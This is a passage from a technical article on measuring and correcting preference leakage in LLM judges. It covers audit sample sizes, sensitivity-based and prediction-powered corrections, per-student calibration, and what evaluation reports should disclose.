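| LLaMA-3.3 | 33.5% | -24.8 | 3.7 | -3.6 |
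| Gemini-1.5 | 71.4% | 32.0 | 19.6 | 15.9 |

The row estimates are badly misleading because they make LLaMA-3.3 look strongly biased against its own student, which every judge and the human annotators rated the weakest of the three. The column estimates are much closer to the errors measured with human labels, and they correctly identify Gemini as the most biased judge. But they get the sign wrong for LLaMA-3.3, which appears to favour its own student only because Gemini rated that student so low. The human annotators rated the student slightly higher than LLaMA-3.3 did. With only 100 questions, errors of a few points may be chance, but the example shows why comparisons between judges can't replace human labels.

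A developer who has already trained one student, and can't afford to train others, can compare that student before and after it learned from the generator's answers. A related judge $J$ and an unrelated judge $J'$ score both versions. The leakage estimate is the extra improvement that the related judge sees:

$$
D=\bigl[S_J(\text{after})-S_J(\text{before})\bigr]-\bigl[S_{J'}(\text{after})-S_{J'}(\text{before})\bigr]
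$$

If the related judge's average rises from 5.0 to 7.0 and the unrelated judge's rises from 6.0 to 7.4, then $D=2.0-1.4=0.6$ points. The unrelated judge's greater leniency cancels out because it affects both versions equally. The earlier version should already be able to follow instructions, for instance after training on human-written answers. Otherwise, both judges' scores will rise mostly because the student has learned to answer at all.

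This design takes fewer resources, but its results are easier to misread. A judge that spreads its scores over a wider range will report a larger improvement even if it is unbiased. Training may also have made the answers longer, and the related judge might give longer answers higher scores regardless of who wrote them. Human labels for the same before-and-after pairs would show how much of the improvement was real. Training a second copy of the student on another generator's answers would show whether the related judge rewards any such training or only training on its own text.

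The only change the regression needs is for the term with $\gamma_j$ to mark answers from students whose generator is related to the judge, instead of the judge's own answers. Spiliopoulou and colleagues say that their approach can measure other biases if there is a reference score and a group of answers to which the bias doesn't apply. Answers from students trained on the output of unrelated models or on human text would provide that group. If some students also belong to the judge's family, the regression should keep the family term so that it doesn't count family preference as leakage.

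### How many questions does an audit need?

Suppose a related and an unrelated judge each pick a winner in the same $n$ pairs. Only the pairs on which they differ can reveal a shift. If they differ on a share $\pi$ of the pairs, the standard error of the difference between their win rates is at most about $\sqrt{\pi/n}$. The smallest shift that an audit has an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly

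$$
\delta\approx(1.96+0.84)\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{n}}
$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, which statisticians call power. With 500 pairs and judges that differ on 30% of them,

$$
\delta\approx2.8\sqrt{\frac{0.3}{500}}\approx0.069
$$

or about 7 points. In that audit the judges differ on 150 pairs, and a 7-point shift means that the related judge backs the student in about 92 of those pairs and its opponent in about 58.

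Because the error shrinks only with the square root of $n$, small biases are expensive to detect.

| Shift to detect | Pairs needed if the judges differ on 30% |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 240 |
| 7 points | 480 |
| 5 points | 940 |
| 3 points | 2,600 |
| 1 point | 23,500 |

Here $n$ counts questions, so judging a pair in both orders or several times doesn't increase it.

The same formula applies when human annotators replace the unrelated judge. If the judge and the annotators differ on 30% of pairs, 100 labelled pairs are enough to reliably detect only a bias of about 15 points or more. Gemini's error in the table above is about that large. GPT-4o's is only 5.6 points, so showing that GPT-4o was biased would take many more labels.

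To save money, a developer could have people label only the 150 pairs on which the two judges differ. Those labels are enough to show which judge agrees with people more often, since the judges are either both right or both wrong on the rest. But the labels don't show how often both judges are wrong, so to measure either judge's total bias, the developer also needs people to label a random sample of the pairs on which the judges agree.

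### Is the bias large enough to matter?

A small audit can miss a large bias, so a judge may still be biased even if the audit finds no significant bias. It is more useful to check whether the confidence interval for the bias includes values large enough to change the decision.

Suppose a student beats its rival in 58% of comparisons, and the audit suggests that the judge inflates this figure by 3 points, with an interval from -1 to 7. Even if the bias is 7 points, the student still wins 51% of the time. If the reported win rate were 54%, with the same interval, the true figure could be as low as 47%, and the audit couldn't show which model was better. The bias estimate isn't statistically significant in either case. The win rate also has its own sampling error, so even the 58% result is less certain than these figures suggest.

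An audit has to be precise because neighbouring models on a leaderboard often differ by very little. Awuni and colleagues found that their 6.7-point family effect was larger than eight of the nine gaps between the top ten models on AlpacaEval 2.0, where the median gap was 1.09 points. The effect and the gaps measure different things, so this comparison doesn't show that family preference has reordered the leaderboard. If the judges differed on 30% of the questions, an audit using all 805 AlpacaEval questions could reliably detect only shifts of about 5 points or more. Detecting a shift as small as the median gap would take nearly 20,000 questions.

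When models rank this closely, an audit can show that a judge is too biased to use, but not that it is fair enough to tell them apart. A developer choosing between two such models would do better to report them as tied or have people compare them directly on the tasks that matter.

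## How can reported scores be corrected for a biased judge?

A developer who knows how often a judge is wrong can correct the overall score it produces without changing the individual verdicts. For preference leakage, this works only if the developer measures the judge's errors separately for each student. It also requires human labels, often so many that the developer could have estimated the score just as well from the labels alone.

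### The correction for right-or-wrong verdicts

Let $\theta$ be the share of a student's answers that are truly good, and let $q$ be the share that the judge accepts as good. The judge accepts a share $s$ of the good answers, which is its sensitivity, and a share $f$ of the bad ones, which is its false-positive rate (1 minus its specificity). Its acceptance rate is therefore

$$
q=s\,\theta+f\,(1-\theta)
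$$

and solving for the true rate gives

$$
\theta=\frac{q-f}{s-f}
$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to LLM judges. The correction also works for pairwise comparisons without ties, where the "good" answer is the one people prefer. If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.3 picks the student in 54% of comparisons, the student's true win rate is (0.54 − 0.3)/(0.9 − 0.3) = 40%.

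With those error rates, a student that never gave a good answer would still score 30%, and a perfect student would score only 90%. Scores therefore span only 60 points, so a real difference of 10 points between two students shrinks to 6. The judge overrates students whose true rate of good answers is below 75% and underrates those above it.

The correction becomes unreliable when $s$ and $f$ are close, because it divides by their difference. If they are equal, the judge accepts good and bad answers equally often, and no formula can recover the true rate from its verdicts.

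### Why each student needs its own error rates

A judge with preference leakage has different error rates for different students. Suppose two students each answer correctly 50% of the time. The judge's sensitivity is 0.9 for both, but it accepts 20% of the unrelated student's wrong answers and 40% of the related student's. A developer who calibrates on an equal mixture of the two will find a false-positive rate of 0.3.

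| | Unrelated student | Related student | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Raw score from the judge | 55% | 65% | 10 points |
| Corrected with the pooled rate of 0.3 | 41.7% | 58.3% | 16.7 points |
| Corrected with separate rates | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

The pooled correction widens the false gap caused by leakage. It subtracts 0.3 from both scores and divides both by 0.6, which increases any gap between them by two thirds. This would be right if the gap were real, because the judge's errors would have shrunk it.

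A pooled correction can't change a ranking, because it applies the same formula to every student's score and keeps the scores in the same order. To find out whether leakage put the wrong student first, the developer has to calibrate the judge's scores separately for each student.

### How certain is the corrected score?

The corrected score has two sources of uncertainty. One is the test set, as with any benchmark. The other is the calibration set, since the developer only has estimates of $s$ and $f$. If the judge scores $n$ test answers, and the calibration set has $n_1$ good answers and $n_0$ bad ones, the variance of the corrected score is roughly

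$$
\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta)\approx\frac{1}{(s-f)^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{n}+\frac{\theta^2 s(1-s)}{n_1}+\frac{(1-\theta)^2 f(1-f)}{n_0}\right]
$$

For example, the judge with $s=0.9$ and $f=0.3$ gives a student with a true rate of 50% a raw score of 60%. With 1,000 test answers, the usual margin of error around the raw score is 3 points, so the interval doesn't include the true rate. With 100 good and 100 bad calibration answers, the margin around the corrected score is about 10 points. Even an unlimited number of test answers would only reduce this margin to 9 points, because the calibration terms don't depend on $n$.

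Comparing two students is harder still. In the leakage example, 200 calibration labels for each student would leave a margin of error of about 13 points on the difference between them, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. That is wider than the false 10-point gap in the raw scores.

To make the interval reliable with small calibration sets, Lee and colleagues add one correct and one incorrect verdict to the counts behind each error rate. Otherwise, a judge that happened to make no mistakes on 20 answers would appear perfect. They also suggest labelling about ten good and ten bad answers first, then using the rest of the labelling budget on whichever kind adds more uncertainty.

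Nobody knows which answers are good until people have labelled them, so finding enough of the rarer kind takes extra work. Using the judge's verdicts to choose which answers to label can distort the results. If people labelled only the answers that the judge had accepted, its sensitivity and false-positive rate would both come out as 100%.

### Tests of the correction

Lee and colleagues first simulated a judge with the same error rates, using 1,000 test answers and 200 calibration labels. The usual 95% confidence interval around the raw score almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values where the judge's two kinds of error nearly cancelled. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time.

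They then used human votes from Chatbot Arena to estimate the win rates of six models from 2023, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. For each model, they calibrated the judge on a random 10% of the pairs and tested the correction on the other 90%, repeating this 100 times. The correction brought the average error close to zero for all six models, and the intervals contained the true win rate in 95 to 99% of the trials. The intervals were wide, with margins of roughly 9 to 13 points.

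This is also the closest thing to a test on preference leakage. At least two of the six models, Vicuna and Alpaca, were trained on output from OpenAI's models, which makes GPT-4.1-mini a related judge for them. Separate calibration removed their average error too, although the study didn't set out to measure how much of that error came from their relation to the judge.

A correction can remove the average error and still make a ranking less reliable. The researchers checked how often three other judges ranked all six models in the same order as the human votes did.

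| Judge | Share of pairs used for calibration | Correct order, raw scores | Correct order, corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1's raw scores usually ranked the models correctly, and correcting them with few labels mainly added noise. Two pairs of neighbouring models were about 6 points apart in the human votes, which is less than the typical margin of error. With four times as many calibration labels, the correction helped. A developer should therefore check that the interval is narrower than the gaps between the models before using corrected scores to rank them.

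### Would human labels alone be better?

Instead of calibrating a judge with 200 labels, people could label 200 of the student's test answers and report the result. For a true rate of 50%, this gives a margin of about 7 points, smaller than the corrected judge's 9 points even with unlimited verdicts.

Lee and colleagues worked out that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity must exceed about 85% on both before the correction can beat human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, including Claude Opus 4.6, was accurate enough. Whether a judge qualifies also depends on the task. GPT-4.1-mini did qualify on AlpacaEval, where the aim was to estimate GPT-4's win rate.

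The savings are rare even on questions with clear answers. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, had eight models judge one another's answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. They calculated error rates separately for each of the 56 pairs of judge and judged model. Only six pairs would need fewer human labels to calibrate the judge than to check the answers directly. No pairs would on MMMU-Pro, a similar benchmark with images.

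A judge's overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether it will save labels. Claude Sonnet 5 was right about 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but using it would take four times as many labels as checking the answers by hand. GPT-5.5 had answered 80.5% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been almost as accurate. The best case was GPT-5.5 judging Llama-3.1-8B, where it was right 89% of the time and would reduce the number of labels by about 31%.

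The judge's running costs reduce the savings further. In the six favourable combinations, the judge was cheaper only if a human label cost more than a threshold, which ranged from $0.09 to $21.55 depending on the combination. These thresholds are too low, because Choi and colleagues left out the cost of finding enough good and bad answers to calibrate on.

### Prediction-powered inference

The correction wastes some of what the labels show. It uses them only to measure the judge's errors and ignores the share of labelled answers that were good, which is itself an estimate of the true rate. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses both kinds of information. Let $J$ be the judge's score for an answer and $H$ the human score. The judge scores $n$ test answers, and people also score a random sample of $m$ answers from the same test:

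$$
\hat\theta_{\mathrm{PPI}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}J_i+\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(H_j-J_j\right)
$$

The corrected score is the judge's average on the whole test plus the average difference between human and judge scores (human minus judge) on a labelled sample. If the judge gives a student an average of 7.4 out of 10 on the whole test, and on the labelled sample the judge averages 7.5 while people average 6.8, the corrected score is 7.4 + (6.8 − 7.5) = 6.7.

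The formula works with any numerical score, so it can correct grades as well as right-or-wrong verdicts. For pairwise preferences, a win can count as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. The sensitivity correction also works for grades, but it needs an error rate for every combination of true grade and judged grade. Lee and colleagues simulated a six-grade scale for reviewing papers, on which the judge overused the middle grades. It marked 312 of 1,000 papers as "weak accept" when the true number was 250, and the correction reduced the count to 265. But six grades involve 30 separate error rates, so a small calibration set will leave some of them very uncertain.

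PPI helps when the judge's errors vary less than the human scores do. A later version lets the developer decide how heavily to rely on the judge, using a weight $\lambda$:

$$
\hat\theta_{\lambda}=\bar H_m+\lambda\left(\bar J_n-\bar J_m\right)
$$

Here $\bar H_m$ and $\bar J_m$ are the human and judge averages on the labelled sample, and $\bar J_n$ is the judge's average on the whole test. A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives the original formula. If the judge has scored far more answers than people have, the best weight makes $m$ labels as informative as

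$$
\frac{m}{1-R^2}
$$

labels without a judge, where $R$ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones.

The table compares the methods for the judge with $s=0.9$ and $f=0.3$, assuming a true rate of 50%, 200 labels and unlimited judge verdicts.

| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 6.9 points |
| Sensitivity correction | 8.9 points |
| PPI | 6.0 points |
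| PPI with the best weight | 5.5 points |

With the best weight, 200 human labels combined with the judge's scores give about as precise an estimate as 320 human labels alone. Choi and colleagues compared human labelling only with the sensitivity correction, so some of the judges that looked useless in their study might reduce the number of human labels needed under PPI. However, they warn that estimating the weight from few labels adds uncertainty.

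PPI also needs separate calibration for each student. In the leakage example, the judge overrates the unrelated student by 5 points and the related one by 15. Subtracting the pooled average of 10 from both gives 45% and 55%, which leaves the false 10-point gap unchanged. Correcting each student's score with labels for that student would give 50% for both.

### Which correction suits old calibration data?

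PPI requires the labelled answers to be a random sample of the test. The judge with $s=0.9$ and $f=0.3$ overrates a student by 10 points when half the answers are good, but by 20 points when only a quarter are. If the developer measured the error on an old set with 25% good answers and applied it to a test with 50%, PPI would give 40%.

The sensitivity correction would still give 50%, because it depends on how the judge treats good and bad answers, not how many there are of each. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in simulations where the share of good answers in the calibration set varied from 25% to 75%. This makes the method attractive for benchmarks that reuse one set of labels for years.

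That advantage disappears if the error rates themselves change, and preference leakage changes them. Labels collected for an older, unrelated student don't show how the judge will treat a new student trained on the judge's own answers. The same problem arises with a single student if the calibration set has a different mix of tasks from the test set. As one solution, Lee and colleagues suggest estimating error rates separately for groups of answers, such as short and long ones, and combining the corrected results.

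### A corrected judge can still be uninformative

Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, show that the average is the easy part of a judge's scores to correct. They compared 33 combinations of model and judging method with workers experienced in the relevant occupation, who rated AI answers to workplace tasks from 1 to 9, where 7 meant usable without edits. The workers rated 61.1% of the test answers at 7 or above, while the judges' figures for the same answers ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%.

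After calibration on worker ratings, every judge with nearly complete results had an average error of at most 0.003 points. But the best calibrated judge explained only 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings. Much of the remaining variation may come from disagreement between workers, since each answer had only one rating. Even so, the judge added little to what a developer would know from the average rating alone.

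A correction also has to target the number the developer will report. When the researchers calibrated the judges to match the average rating and then counted scores of 7 or more to estimate the share of usable answers, the typical judge was still off by 10.7 percentage points. Calibrating directly on whether an answer was usable reduced the error to 0.1 points or less. However, ignoring the judge and assuming that every answer had the same chance of being usable estimated the overall share about as well.

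PPI helped little with such judges. At an $R^2$ of 0.085, the best possible weight makes 100 labels as informative as about 109 without the judge, and narrows the margin of error by about 4%. In the study, the original form of PPI gave no consistent gain, and the weighted form changed the spread of the estimates by −4% to +2%.

Most of these judges still beat chance at picking which of two answers workers preferred, and the best was right 65.8% of the time. But a simple model based on word frequencies and trained on worker ratings reached 64.3%. Before paying for a judge and a correction, a developer can run a similar baseline on the same labels to see whether the judge adds anything.

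### Adjusting scores without human labels

If several judges have scored the same answers, a regression can estimate how differently related judges behave and remove that difference from the scores. *CAREBench* did this for family preference. Its model predicted whether a judge would call an answer unacceptable:

$$
\log\frac{P_{mj}}{1-P_{mj}}=\alpha+r_m+t_j+\beta\,\mathbf 1[F(m)=F(j)]
$$

Here $P_{mj}$ is the probability that judge $j$ rejects an answer from model $m$, $r_m$ represents how often the model's answers deserve rejection, $t_j$ represents how strict the judge is, and $\beta$ is the effect of the judge and model belonging to the same family. To adjust the scores, a developer sets $\beta$ to zero and recalculates each model's rejection rate.

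The regression, fitted to 7,489 verdicts, showed a modest family preference that did not appear in a plain comparison of rejection rates. The estimated $\beta$ was −0.35, which lowers the odds of rejection by about 30%. If unrelated judges rejected 30% of a model's answers, an equally strict judge from its own family would reject about 23%. The adjustment didn't change the researchers' conclusions about which models were safer.

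To correct for preference leakage, the last term in the regression would indicate whether the judge is related to the model that generated the student's training data, instead of indicating a shared family. Each student would need verdicts from at least one related judge and one unrelated judge, or the regression couldn't separate leakage from quality.

The adjustment assumes that the unrelated judges are right on average, so it doesn't remove any preference that all the judges share. It also assumes that every relation between a judge and a model has an effect of the same size. In Awuni and colleagues' panel, a judge from the same family raised Gemma's score far more than Llama's, so subtracting the average increase from both would penalise Llama and leave Gemma with an advantage. A developer without human labels can use this method to see how sensitive a result is to related judges, but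 shouldn't present the adjusted figure as the true score.

### When the human labels are wrong

All the corrections based on human labels inherit the annotators' mistakes. If annotators accept 90% of good answers and 10% of bad ones, they will give a student with a true rate of 80% a score of 74%, and even a perfect correction will reproduce that score. Choi and colleagues show that the same formula can correct the annotators' scores if experts have correctly labeled enough cases to measure how often the annotators are wrong.

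Correcting the judge's error rates this way also assumes that the judge and the annotators make mistakes independently, which is doubtful for preference leakage. If fluent, well-formatted answers mislead both, the judge will agree with the annotators on the answers that both got wrong, and it will look more accurate than it is.

Calibration can also become outdated. In the Mistral experiment, rewording the judging prompt changed one leakage score considerably. After changing the prompt, updating the judge or retraining the student, evaluators therefore need at least a small new sample of labels to check that the old error rates still apply.

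### What should a report disclose?

Lyu and Thompson propose a reporting standard for scores that come from LLM judges. It covers how the judge handles ties, how its scores are distributed, how it compares with simple baselines and whether the final test used fresh data. It has no item on training lineage, without which readers can't tell that leakage is possible. A report that compares students should therefore include at least:

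- the judge's exact version, its prompt and settings, and whether it saw each pair in both orders
- the generator behind each student's training data and any known relation to the judge
- the raw score next to the corrected one, and the method of correction
- the number of human labels for each student, how the developer chose the answers to label, and how well the annotators agreed
- the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate for each student
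- an interval that reflects both the test set and the calibration set.

For the related student in the leakage example, with 5,000 judged answers and 100 good and 100 bad calibration answers, such a report might read: "The judge, which also wrote this student's training data, accepted 65% of the student's answers. Corrected for the judge's errors on this student, the estimate is 50%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 62%." The raw score would have had a margin of error of about 1 point.

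Without human labels, the report should give the raw scores from a related and an unrelated judge side by side and state that neither is corrected. Averaging the scores would hide the disagreement, which is then readers' only sign of leakage.
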